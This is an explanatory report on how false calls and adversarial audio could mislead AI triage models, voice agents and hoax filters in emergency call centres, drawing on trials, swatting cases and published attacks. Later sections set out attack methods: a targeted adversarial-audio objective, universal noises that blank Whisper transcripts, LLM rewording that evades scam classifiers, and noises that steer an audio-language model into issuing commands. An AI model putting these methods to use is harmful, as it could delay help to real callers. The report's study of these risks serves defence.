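# Adversarial inputs to automated emergency call systems: how false calls could mislead them, and how to test for it

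## How software sorts emergency calls

An emergency call centre answers calls to 911, 112, 999 and similar numbers. A call-taker finds out where the caller is and what has happened, then assigns a priority that determines how soon an ambulance, fire engine or police car sets off, or whether one goes at all. Software has begun to do parts of this work. Some programs transcribe what the caller says. Others, called triage models, estimate from the call what has happened and how urgent it is. On non-emergency lines, an artificial voice may hold the whole conversation. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, put the share of 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating artificial intelligence at 42%, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The "evaluating" group may include centres that have only watched a sales demonstration, so the share using the software daily is presumably much lower.

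An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately made or altered to make a model give a wrong output. In a call centre, this could be a false story told by a person, a recording with altered sound, or speech generated by software. Hoax callers deceived human call-takers long before triage models existed, but false calls can now mislead the software too, and it has weaknesses that people do not share. The harm from a wrong output depends on the stage at which the software handles a call and on what a person then does with the output.

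### The path of a call

The telephone network delivers an emergency caller's voice together with data about the call, usually the phone number and an estimate of the caller's position. Some centres act on this data before anyone has spoken. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, describes "geofencing" for a disaster such as a collapsed building, in which every call from a marked area goes to a recorded safety message and calls from outside it go to a call-taker. The position estimate alone then determines which callers reach a person.

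Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. This rate can be very high on emergency calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. In one, the best of three speech models had a word error rate of 42%. In another, on simulated French calls, a model trained on similar calls reached 16%, against 36% for Whisper, a general-purpose speech model. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for Caribbean call centres, is based on the observation that people under acute stress shift towards more creole-heavy speech, which recognition software handles worst. The design would flag unreliable transcripts so that the call-taker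 knows to listen to the audio.

The transcript goes to the triage model. In a Copenhagen system that looks for cardiac arrest, a neural network transcribes the audio and a classifier uses the result, without a person in between, to predict whether the patient's heart has stopped. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system gives the call-taker no reason for its prediction. Seattle's fire chief has said that the prompts his call-takers see depend on the caller's pace and tone as well as the words. A Swedish model works mainly from the answers and free-text notes that a nurse enters during the call, so anyone trying to mislead it would probably have to mislead the nurse first.

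Such a model outputs a probability, so someone has to set an alert threshold, the value above which the software warns the call-taker or changes the call's priority. The Copenhagen model updated its estimate every second from everything said so far, and once the estimate passed the threshold, a conspicuous warning could appear on the call-taker's main screen. Call-takers were free to ignore the warning, but those who heeded it had instructions to dispatch an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

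An error can enter at any of these points, and later components will mostly pass it on. For example, the classifier processes a wrongly transcribed word as if the caller had said it. Only the call-taker, who hears the audio, is well placed to notice the mistake.

### Software that advises, answers or filters

Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Seattle's fire department has used live prompts from the Danish company Corti since December 2023. Corti's program analyses every medical 911 call, and when a case looks minor, an on-screen message suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The call-taker decides, and the department says it does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology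 with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department now puts the increase at 32%.

Neither figure shows whether the right callers went there. The department had no outcome figures to share in May 2026, and the city does not track how long nurse-line patients wait for an ambulance. Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make call-takers use the nurse line more consistently, but has acknowledged that they did not. Officials have since told the city council that the University of Washington is evaluating the programme (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). (The city's August 2026 assessment, Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, covers a different Corti product, a note-taking app for paramedics.) Sayre has said that the next step is to turn the prompts on for more serious calls, where a wrong prompt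 would do more harm.

Voice agents answer calls themselves. The best known is probably Ava, made by the Seattle start-up Aurelian. It has processed more than 200,000 calls on the non-emergency lines of Snohomish County, Washington, since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Ava takes the caller's name, address and reason for calling, and transfers the call to a person if it seems urgent. It went live on the day of a severe storm, and the line received roughly 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours. Ava flagged 149 of them as potential emergencies, including one from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. People with emergencies do ring the non-emergency number, so a centre cannot assume that the line carries only routine risk. FOX 13 Seattle did not report how many emergencies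 Ava failed to flag, which would be the most useful figure.

The same county uses a second Aurelian program, Cora, on 911 calls. Cora never speaks to the caller. It has an advisory role, checking off the information the call-taker has collected.

Voice agents have spread quickly in 2026, and the figures that centres publish about them mostly concern workload:

| Centre | Reported result |
|---|---|
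| Willamette Valley, Oregon (April 2026) | Ava handled 60.7% of calls on the lines in the test, against a target of 40% |
| Norfolk, Virginia (October 2026) | The agent handled over 40% of non-emergency calls |
| Santa Maria, California (October 2026) | The agent resolved 17 of its first 208 calls, about 8% |

The Oregon figure comes from Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*, the Norfolk figure from WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, and the last from KSBY's *Santa Maria Police launch first phase of AI-powered dispatch system*. They are hard to compare because "handled" and "resolved" may not mean the same thing, and Santa Maria had started with a narrow set of reports. None of them measures whether the agent dealt with calls correctly. In Utah, FOX 13 News Utah's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*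 reported that 24 of the state's 28 emergency call centres already used such an agent. The Salt Lake Valley centre scheduled its own to start on 4 December 2026, on non-emergency lines only. In KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, the centre's director said that callers would be transferred to a live call-taker at any sign of an emergency.

New Orleans has used software to filter calls to 911 itself since autumn 2023. After a car crash, dozens or hundreds of people may ring about the same wreck, and someone calling about a heart attack joins the queue behind them. According to the centre's own explanation, OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool takes a call only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The tool asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any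 answer other than yes returns the caller to the queue for a person. A caller who says yes hears that the centre knows about the crash, that anyone involved or with more to report should stay on the line, and that others may hang up.

An early newspaper story said that software would answer 911 calls in place of people, but the newspaper corrected it, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). In a smaller discrepancy, the magazine Government Technology reports that every caller near a live crash goes straight to the tool, while the centre says this happens only when call-takers are busy. The centre is the more direct source, and its director described the same condition to NTIA.

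The danger of a wrong output in each role depends largely on who hears the call. In Seattle, a trained person hears the same words as Corti and can disagree with its prompts. On a line that Ava answers, nobody hears the caller live unless the software transfers the call, and a missed emergency stays missed until the caller insists or someone reviews the record. The New Orleans filter can stand between a 911 caller and a person, which would be the riskiest position if the tool were not so narrow. It asks one question and passes the call to a person for almost any answer. However, it relies on an accurate position estimate and list of live crashes, and a caller with a separate emergency nearby who says yes by mistake could be left thinking that help is on its way.

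### The Copenhagen trial

The fullest test on live calls of a model that advises call-takers took place in Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer medical emergency calls for 1.8 million people. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran the model on incoming calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random-number program determined whether the call-taker saw the alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls in this way, then excluded 4,588, the great majority because no cardiac arrest had occurred, and analysed the 654 that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests.

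Call-takers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the model's alert came about 20 seconds sooner on average. Call-takers began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without, which was also not a significant difference.

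This negative result is weaker than it looks. Only calls that the model had flagged could enter the trial, and the arrests in those calls seem to have been easier to recognise. Call-takers recognised 90.5% of arrests in the control group, compared with 77.5% across all the calls that the model processed. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but the control group's rate left room for an improvement of only 9.5 points, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

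The trial does show that call-takers can miss a cardiac arrest even when the software correctly alerts them to it. This happened in 22 calls. Call-takers missed another 32 arrests in the control group, so acting on every alert would have caught 54 more in total. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained staff more thoroughly in using the tool. Their servers were also too small for the load, and the model processed only about three-quarters of incoming calls.

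### Why most alerts are false

Over 169,049 calls, the model had higher sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) than the call-takers, at 85.0% against 77.5%. Its specificity (the share of other cases correctly left unflagged) was lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%. Only 1,110 of the calls, or 0.7%, concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. The model raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the remaining calls, which number nearly 168,000, so it produced roughly 4,400 false alarms.

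| | Arrests flagged | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of flagged calls that were arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 943 | 167 | about 4,370 | 17.8% |
| Call-takers | 860 | 250 | about 670 | 55.8% |

The counts follow from the published rates, so they are approximate. The last column is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 943 ÷ (943 + 4,370) ≈ 17.8%

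More than four alerts in five were therefore false, although the model was right about the vast majority of calls. (Blomberg and colleagues counted 5,847 alerts, over 500 more than these rates imply, which would put the share of true alerts nearer 16%.) The share of false alerts was so high mainly because cardiac arrest is rare. If one call in ten had been an arrest, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have been right in about 78% of its alerts. Raising the model's specificity to the call-takers' 99.6%, with nothing else changed, would also have increased the share of true alerts, to about 58%.

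Human call-takers also flag many calls that turn out not to be strokes. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* compared a Copenhagen model with call-takers on a medical helpline in 2021. The call-takers found 52.7% of strokes, and only 17.1% of the calls they flagged were strokes. The model found 63.0% of strokes, and 24.9% of its flags were correct, so about three in four were still false alarms.

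Because the base rate was low, only about two of the Copenhagen model's roughly twelve alerts a day were real. A deliberately false call that set off an alert would not have stood out among the ten or so false alerts that genuine calls produced each day. A centre therefore could not assume that a false alert came from a deliberately false call.

### Whether call-takers follow the software

In a newer trial, staff were much more willing to follow a model. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish centres at moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of cases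 with the marking and 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Random choice would have sent it to the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model chose in 80.9% of cases when they could see its choice and 54.0% when they could not, so showing the choice changed many decisions. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low, but this had almost no effect. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of high-confidence choices and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, even though the high-confidence choices were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%). This suggests that showing people how confident the model is may be a weak defence on its own.

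It is not clear why staff in Sweden followed the software while staff in Copenhagen often did not. The reason may be that following it in Sweden changed only the order in which patients got an ambulance, since all of them were due one, whereas an alert in Copenhagen called for a full cardiac-arrest response and was usually wrong. If that is the explanation, a misled model would do more harm when it orders a queue than when it raises alarms.

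The Swedish result is fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 of a planned 1,500 situations, for administrative reasons connected with a doctoral thesis, and they warn that a different random seed in the handling of missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials up to August 2026, and rated the Swedish one at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen one as raising some concerns about bias. None of the 11 studies in their review that developed a new model tested it on independent data from elsewhere, so the models' accuracy at other centres is largely unknown, even with honest callers.

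### Over-triage and under-triage

A model can over-triage a call, giving it a higher priority than it needs, or under-triage it, giving it a lower one. Lowering the alert threshold catches more real emergencies but sends more ambulances to people who do not need them. In one study that Lee and colleagues summarise, a model over-triaged 31.1% of cases and under-triaged 8.1%, while call-centre specialists over-triaged 45.7% and under-triaged 6.7%. The model's overall accuracy was higher, at 60.8% against 47.6%, but that does not show it was safer, which depends on how many needless dispatches one would accept to avoid a single missed emergency.

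The harms of over-triage and under-triage differ because they fall on different people. Over-triage ties up a crew, so whoever needs the next ambulance waits longer, usually briefly but occasionally for a long time. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert in their trial would have added 1,519 ambulances to 56,449, an increase of 2.7%, which a well-staffed service might well think worthwhile for 54 more recognised cardiac arrests. Under-triage delays help for the patient the call was about, and if that patient's heart has stopped, the delay may be fatal. Under-triage is also harder to detect, because a crew that finds nothing wrong can report back within the hour, but a caller whom the centre has diverted may drop out of its records. In Seattle in 2022, before the Corti prompts began, a 71-year-old woman whom the fire department had transferred to the nurse line waited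 more than ten hours for an ambulance and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate that the ambulance contractor has since settled. Beekman reported that the city cannot tell how unusual her wait was because it no longer tracks such waits.

The usual preference for giving a call too high a priority rather than too low is riskier with police calls, because a needless armed response can endanger the person at the address, whereas a needless ambulance wastes a crew's time.

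## Who makes false calls, and what misleading the software would achieve

Hoax callers already exploit the preference for sending too much help rather than too little. In swatting, someone reports a shooting, bomb or hostage-taking that does not exist in order to send armed police to the target's address. Call-takers usually have to act on the report before they can check it. In KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, an NPR story from 2026, April Heinze of NENA, an association that represents 911 staff, said that centres respond strongly even when a call shows signs of being a hoax. A person who wants an armed response therefore does not need to mislead a triage model. Misleading the software would be more useful to someone with another aim, such as delaying help for a real caller, but the public record of hoax calls contains very little about such people.

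### How often centres meet hoaxes

Recent American figures come from a survey by APCO International, another association of emergency communications staff, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a group that shares information about cyber threats. It ran from 4 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 and drew 766 responses. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives these counts for the previous year:

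| Swatting incidents handled | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 8.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 473 | 61.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 13.1% |
| More than 10 | 68 | 8.9% |
| Unable to track them | 60 | 7.8% |

In all, 641 respondents (84%) had handled at least one incident, but this does not mean that 84% of American centres had one. APCO's members and industry contacts chose whether to answer, and those who had dealt with swatting were presumably more likely to do so, which would raise the figure. APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* also describes the respondents as individual professionals, so two colleagues could have reported the same call. Poor record-keeping would lower the figure, because 60 respondents could not track incidents and many centres log swatting under broad headings such as "false alarm", which makes it hard to find later.

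The figures for AI-generated voices do not agree. The Alliance counts 262 instances of call-takers encountering one. NPR's story, citing the same survey, says callers had targeted about 14% of dispatchers with AI tools. If each instance came from a different respondent, 262 would be 34% of respondents, whereas 14% would be about 107 people. Neither publication explains the difference.

The 262 also depends on what call-takers thought they heard, typically a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. They would have missed any synthetic voice that sounded natural, and they may have counted some disguised human ones. For example, Burbank Police Department's *False Bomb Threat at Burbank High School* (2026) says that the caller who made a false bomb threat and demanded money at the California school in April 2026 seemed to be using a voice-modulating device. Such a device alters a person's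 speech instead of generating it, but altered and generated speech could be hard to tell apart over a phone line.

### From Torswats to Yuba County

Swatters have used synthetic voices since at least 2023. That year, VICE reported on a seller of hoax calls, known as Torswats on the messaging app Telegram, who charged $75 to close a school and $50 to have police handcuff someone and search the house. Torswats had posted 35 recordings of calls, and all but two seemed to feature a synthetic voice. The voice answered call-takers' questions, such as where the caller was and what had happened, in close to real time. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database still lists the program that produced the voice as unidentified.

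The U.S. Department of Justice later linked the alias to Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, in *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024). He made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, and in February 2025 a court sentenced him to 48 months in prison. According to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, officers entered some homes with their weapons drawn, and the calls left police and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies. The posted recordings cover less than a tenth of his calls, so it is unclear how many of the others used a synthetic voice.

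VICE's reporters thought the voice sounded artificial, and police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that the threats against a high school there in February 2023 were made with an automated or synthesised voice. The school still went into lockdown, and police searched it. Because centres send officers anyway, a more convincing voice may change the outcome of a bomb threat less than one would expect. A synthetic voice probably helps the hoaxer more by hiding their own voice and letting one person make many calls with little effort.

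In the more recent case, someone used an AI-generated voice to phone in a bomb threat against Wheatland Union High School in Yuba County, California, on 18 August 2026. Police and dog teams, some from a nearby Air Force base, searched the campus and found nothing, and the school cancelled the day's classes. According to CBS News' *AI-generated bomb threat at Yuba County schools disrupts classes* (2026), a similar threat the next morning named the high school and a middle school, and the middle school closed for the day. After a third call, which mentioned only "schools in Wheatland", the two districts opened every school on the normal schedule. Nicole Newman, the high school district's superintendent, told families that police had searched the campuses again and judged the call not credible.

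Officials described the Wheatland calls as part of a series against schools across the country that summer. Days earlier, bomb threats had closed a school district in Georgia, and WSB-TV's *AI bomb threats shut down Georgia school district, FBI investigating* (2026) reported that authorities there believed threats in two counties were related. None of these accounts mentions triage software or explains how officials established that AI had generated the voice.

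In its public warning on swatting, updated in August 2026, the FBI said that swatters used to target private individuals they had a grudge against, but that more of them now target schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings, often several at once. The Alliance still ranks private homes as the most frequent target. Both may be right, because the FBI is describing a change and the Alliance is reporting a year's total. The warning also lists signs of a hoax, including only one call about an event that many people should have witnessed, mispronounced local names, and a caller who sounds calm or scripted. The FBI advises weighing these signs together, which is sensible because many honest callers would show one of them.

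### Why hoaxes arrive on ordinary phone numbers

Most swatters do not dial 911, according to Heinze. They call the ordinary ten-digit number of a police department or courthouse, which transfers them to the emergency call centre. One reason is that the network routes a 911 call to the centre serving the caller's own area, so a swatter several states away from the target would reach the wrong centre. A 911 call also gives the centre the caller's location, a callback number and the name of the phone's owner. The FBI adds that people who call over the internet may be unable to dial 911 directly.

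This helps to explain two statements that seem to conflict. Heinze said that it is "really impossible to spoof your location on 911". In the survey, however, 549 respondents named caller ID spoofing, which makes a false number appear on the call-taker's screen, as the main barrier to verifying a call. Location and caller ID are different pieces of data. A call to a ten-digit line typically arrives with a number and no location, so call-takers have little to check except the number, which the caller can falsify. Spoofing may be such a common obstacle because hoaxers avoid 911, where their location would expose them.

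Heinze's statement is still probably too absolute. The Dubuque police told VICE that the calls in their case went to 911, but did not say what location data came with them. A centre would be taking a risk if it trusted every 911 call because of its location.

In some hoaxes the false caller never speaks to the centre. CBS News' *Yuba County school lockdown leaves parents frustrated over information from officials* describes another Yuba County case, in which someone phoned a school and threatened it, and staff rang the sheriff's office while the person was still on the line. Any software analysing the staff's call would have received a real phone number and the sincere, worried voice of someone who believed the false story. A check for spoofed numbers or a detector of synthetic speech would therefore have found nothing.

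### Voice agents on the same lines

Call centres are installing voice agents on non-emergency lines, which hoaxers prefer. In San Diego County, an agent called Hyper has answered the sheriff's non-emergency line since March 2026. The line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, and Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* notes that Hyper can transfer callers into the queue for 911 operators. Aurelian, which makes a voice agent called Ava, now serves more than 60 agencies. At one of them, in Lake County, Indiana, Ava answered over 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

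A program may therefore be the first to answer a hoax call on such a line, but it would probably pass the call on to a person. In Norfolk, for example, calls that need police or firefighters go to a live operator, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). The hoaxer only has to tell the program the same story they would tell the operator.

The agent could still make the hoax harder to catch. A call-taker who joins after the transfer has missed the caller's first words, and may believe the story more readily because the software classed it as urgent. No study has tested this on hoax calls, but the concern is reasonable because staff in the Swedish ambulance trial followed the model's choice about four times in five. The transfer also takes up 911 call-takers' time. In an industry survey that Police1 summarised, 79% of centres had the same staff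 handling both kinds of call.

John Snapp of Intrado, which sells emergency communication services, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Is AI Coming to 9-1-1?* (2025) that non-emergency lines still receive a lot of real emergencies. He has a product to sell, but the storm calls that Ava flagged in Snohomish County support him. It would be a mistake to apply the FBI's indicator as a rule and distrust every emergency reported on these lines, because that would penalise people who need help.

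### Whether anyone has attacked the software

No publicly recorded hoax appears to have been designed to mislead a triage model rather than a person. The charging document against Filion defines swatting in terms of deceiving dispatchers, and every case above fits that description.

The nearest thing to an exception involved nuisance calls, which were aimed at the staff rather than the software. Route Fifty's *911 looks to AI to filter out non-emergency calls* (2025) reported that people who had watched an online video flooded the non-emergency line of a centre in Weber County, Utah. One of them called more than 250 times in two and a half hours. The centre was testing a chatbot from Motorola Solutions and set it to intercept the calls, many of which came from blocked or disposable numbers.

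It is debatable how reassuring this is. Centres would have trouble noticing an attack on a model among the false alerts that honest calls already produce. They would also have trouble connecting several attacks, since 277 of the survey's respondents said that no central or outside body tracks their swatting data. On the other hand, there is good reason to expect few attempts to raise a call's priority by technical means, because lying to a call-taker already works, though this reasoning does not apply to attacks with other aims.

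### What an attacker could want from the software

**Raising a false call's priority** is the attacker's easiest aim. Attackers choose every word they say, and everyone knows that a gun or a stopped heart is urgent. Knowing the particular model helps only where its score outweighs a person's judgement, for instance if a centre let the software set the priority of a call that a sceptical call-taker would have questioned.

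**Lowering a real call's priority** could do more harm but is much harder, because somebody else is making the call. The attacker would need to influence what that caller says, the sound that reaches the phone, the line, or the system around the call. Remote strangers can rarely do this, though people close to the victim sometimes can. An abusive partner who calls for an injured person can describe the injury as trivial, and a triage model that scores the description will score it low. A human call-taker could believe the same account, but might ask to speak to the patient.

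Attackers could also target other parts of the emergency response system. In *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, Mark Reddish (2025) imagines a cloned voice of a station officer telling a fire crew to take its engine out of service for training. When a real fire breaks out nearby, the call gets the right priority, but the crew is unavailable to respond. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires no access to the triage model, and Reddish thinks that a callback to confirm unusual orders would reduce the risk. He also asks whether a department that has just attended nine invented fires should respond fully to the tenth report. Enough false calls could lower the priority of a real one, even if nobody interferes with that call. The Wheatland districts' decision to open after the third threat was sound on the evidence they had, but it shows how repetition changes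 what people do.

**Exhausting capacity** takes many calls but almost no knowledge of the model. The Utah caller, acting alone, burdened a centre. A voice agent can answer far more calls than a person can, so the shortage would instead be among the staff who take its transfers and the crews they send.

**Passing a filter** has become an aim only because centres have begun to screen calls. In the Philippines, the head of the national 911 office says its system can recognise AI-generated and automated calls. *Unified 911 Now Blocks AI and Robo Prank Calls*, from the country's interior department (DILG), reports that prank and abandoned calls have fallen by 98.3% since the system's launch in September 2025. This official claim has no independent test behind it. The figure also combines pranks with calls that people gave up on, so it cannot show how well the filter recognises synthetic speech.

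An attacker has to know roughly what a filter looks for to get past it, and laboratory work on scam calls suggests that rough knowledge can be enough. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to reword transcripts of fraudulent calls while keeping their meaning. The average accuracy of the classifiers tested fell from 97.66% to 81.35%, though one dropped to 64.53% and another still scored 95.89%. A hoaxer who did not know which kind a centre used could therefore not count on getting through, but it would also be unsafe for the centre to assume that its own filter was among the more resistant. The experiment used written transcripts of scams, so it did not test speech recognition or anything particular to emergency calls.

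Deceiving a person and deceiving a classifier may also require different lies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), a language model rewrites false statements to seem truthful either to human readers or to a classifier, exploiting how each makes its decision. Nobody has tested this on emergency calls, but it implies that a story polished for the call-taker might not get the score the attacker wants from the software, and that a call is harder to design if it has to deceive both, which is an argument for keeping a person on the line.

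**Corrupting records or training data** takes the most patience. The attacker's calls must be filed under the wrong label, the centre or its supplier must later train a model on those files, and there must be enough of these calls to affect the model. The risk depends heavily on where the labels come from. The Copenhagen researchers confirmed cardiac arrests against a national registry, where an invented patient would not appear. A model trained on call-takers' own classifications would lack that protection, because a hoax that fooled the call-taker would be labelled as a real emergency. Even so, a few hundred calls spread over a whole country, as in the Torswats case, would be too few to matter among the many thousands that a large centre handles each year.

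False calls can more easily distort how a model handles rare kinds of call, even if no one intends this. The Alliance counts more than 850 verified swatting calls to American schools in the 2023–24 school year. If most of the bomb threats in a centre's files were hoaxes and labelled as such, a model trained on those files would correctly learn that such threats are usually false, and might then give a real one low priority.

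## Sound that the software mishears

Speech recognition can produce a false transcript even when the caller is telling the truth. The cause is sometimes an attacker who has studied the model closely, but more often it is background noise, a long pause or a bad line. Laboratory attacks have improved a great deal since 2018, but ordinary errors are probably the greater danger to a real emergency call centre, and an attacker could provoke some of them without technical skill.

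### From sound to words

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. Recognition software cuts the list into short frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and passes the measurements to a neural network. Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, computes a probability for every letter 50 times for each second of audio, then searches for the most likely sentence. OpenAI's Whisper, which is newer and very widely used, produces one word or part of a word at a time, based on the sound and the text it has already produced. It stops when the most likely next item is a marker for the end of the transcript.

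The likeliest word may be only slightly ahead of the next one, and then a small change in the sound can switch them. Suppose a caller says: "My dad collapsed in the kitchen. He's not breathing. Please send someone quickly." The software could get one of the 13 words wrong in either of these ways:

| Error | Word error rate | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" becomes "chicken" | 7.7% | Odd, but the emergency is still clear |
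| "not" becomes "now" | 7.7% | The patient seems to have recovered |

"Not" and "now" start with the same sound, and a bad line can blur the rest. A triage model that received the second transcript could give a cardiac arrest a low priority, yet the word error rate is the same in both cases. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared 12 speech-to-text models on emergency medical conversations. A model's error rate over a whole conversation did not always reflect its error rate on the symptoms, and the gap varied with the model and the microphone. One study in Lee and colleagues' review found a 42% word error rate on emergency calls. At that rate, five or six of the 13 words above would be wrong, and whether "not" was transcribed correctly would depend partly on luck.

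### Searching for a harmful sound

An attacker can search for a sound that causes the error they want. Let x be the original recording, d a disturbance added to it, and f(x) the transcript that the software produces. An untargeted attack looks for any d that makes the transcript wrong:

f(x + d) ≠ correct transcript

A targeted attack looks for a d that produces a particular sentence t, chosen by the attacker:

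f(x + d) = t

In both cases, every number dᵢ in the disturbance d must satisfy |dᵢ| ≤ ε. The limit ε is meant to keep the disturbance quiet enough for a listener to ignore.

Someone who has the model can find d by calculus. The software works out how a slight change in each number of the recording would affect the probability of t, adjusts all the numbers a little in the helpful direction, and repeats this many times. In its simplest form, the search minimises

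(size of d)² + c × loss(x + d, t)

where the loss measures how far the model is from writing t, and c determines how much the attacker values success over quietness.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this method against DeepSpeech. For each of 100 speech recordings, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random and got DeepSpeech to produce every one exactly. On average, the disturbance was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They also got DeepSpeech to transcribe classical music as sentences. Deleting speech was easier than replacing it, since a disturbance more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech could produce an empty transcript. On an emergency call, losing what the caller said could be as harmful as a false sentence.

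These attacks were not practical against live calls. Each disturbance took about an hour to compute on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when the researchers made ten at once. It fitted only one recording, so nobody could prepare one for a conversation that had not yet happened. It also stopped working when a loudspeaker played it to a microphone. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made progress on the loudspeaker problem in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their disturbances still worked after simulated room distortion, which is an easier test than a real room.

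### What the attacker has to know

Carlini and Wagner had full access to the model, including every parameter. An attacker might have the same access to a 911 centre's recogniser, because the parameters of some recognisers are public. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of one version of Whisper. If a supplier used this version unchanged, an attacker could practise on an exact copy. If the supplier had retrained it, the attacker would have only an approximate copy, which may not be good enough.

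In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) used full access to Whisper to create 0.64-second noises that probably sound like static to a person. Each noise makes the end-of-transcript marker the most likely first output, so Whisper stops before writing anything. They made one for each of eight versions of Whisper and added it to the start of test recordings. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty, whereas a random noise of the same length had no effect.

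This is more practical than the 2018 attack because the same noise works on almost any speech, so an attacker could prepare it before a call. However, the recordings it failed on were much longer than average. An emergency call can last several minutes, and software that transcribes it in pieces would presumably lose only the piece after the noise. A call-taker would also hear the caller normally while the transcript stayed blank, which is a fairly obvious fault. The attack would be more serious for a filter that checks transcripts for signs of a hoax, since a blank transcript contains none.

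Attackers who don't know a model's parameters can submit recordings to it and learn from its outputs. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a speech classifier without knowing its parameters or design, and got the label they wanted in 87% of attempts. This would be hard to do against a call centre, because every attempt would be a phone call and the caller would not see the transcript or the priority given to the call.

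The remaining option is to develop the attack on one model and use it on another. This transfer is unreliable for targeted attacks, even between recent models. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that combine sound, video and text by altering only the sound, with success rates of up to 96%. The attacks transferred poorly between models of different designs. An attacker who does not know which recogniser a centre uses therefore has little chance of making it write a chosen sentence, though making it write nonsense is easier.

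### Models that respond to sound directly

Some newer systems have no separate transcription step. An audio-language model takes in sound and answers in text or speech, so a developer can build a voice agent around it. A successful attack on the model could change what the agent does as well as what it writes down.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio with full access to its parameters. They made noises of two or four seconds that caused it to output one of three phrases, such as a command to delete calendar events. The noises worked in every run, but the model received only the noise, with nobody speaking. The researchers also report that versions designed for a loudspeaker worked when played through the air. Someone near a genuine caller might therefore be able to interfere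 with the call, though a remote hoaxer could not.

Noise added on top of speech had a smaller effect. In a test on 2,000 short recordings, at the quieter of two volumes, the designed noise changed an average of 28% of the words in the model's transcripts, while random noise of similar loudness changed 21%. Much of the damage therefore came from adding any noise at all. *SoundBreak* similarly found that speech recognisers responded mainly to how strong the distortion was, and much less to how cleverly it was designed.

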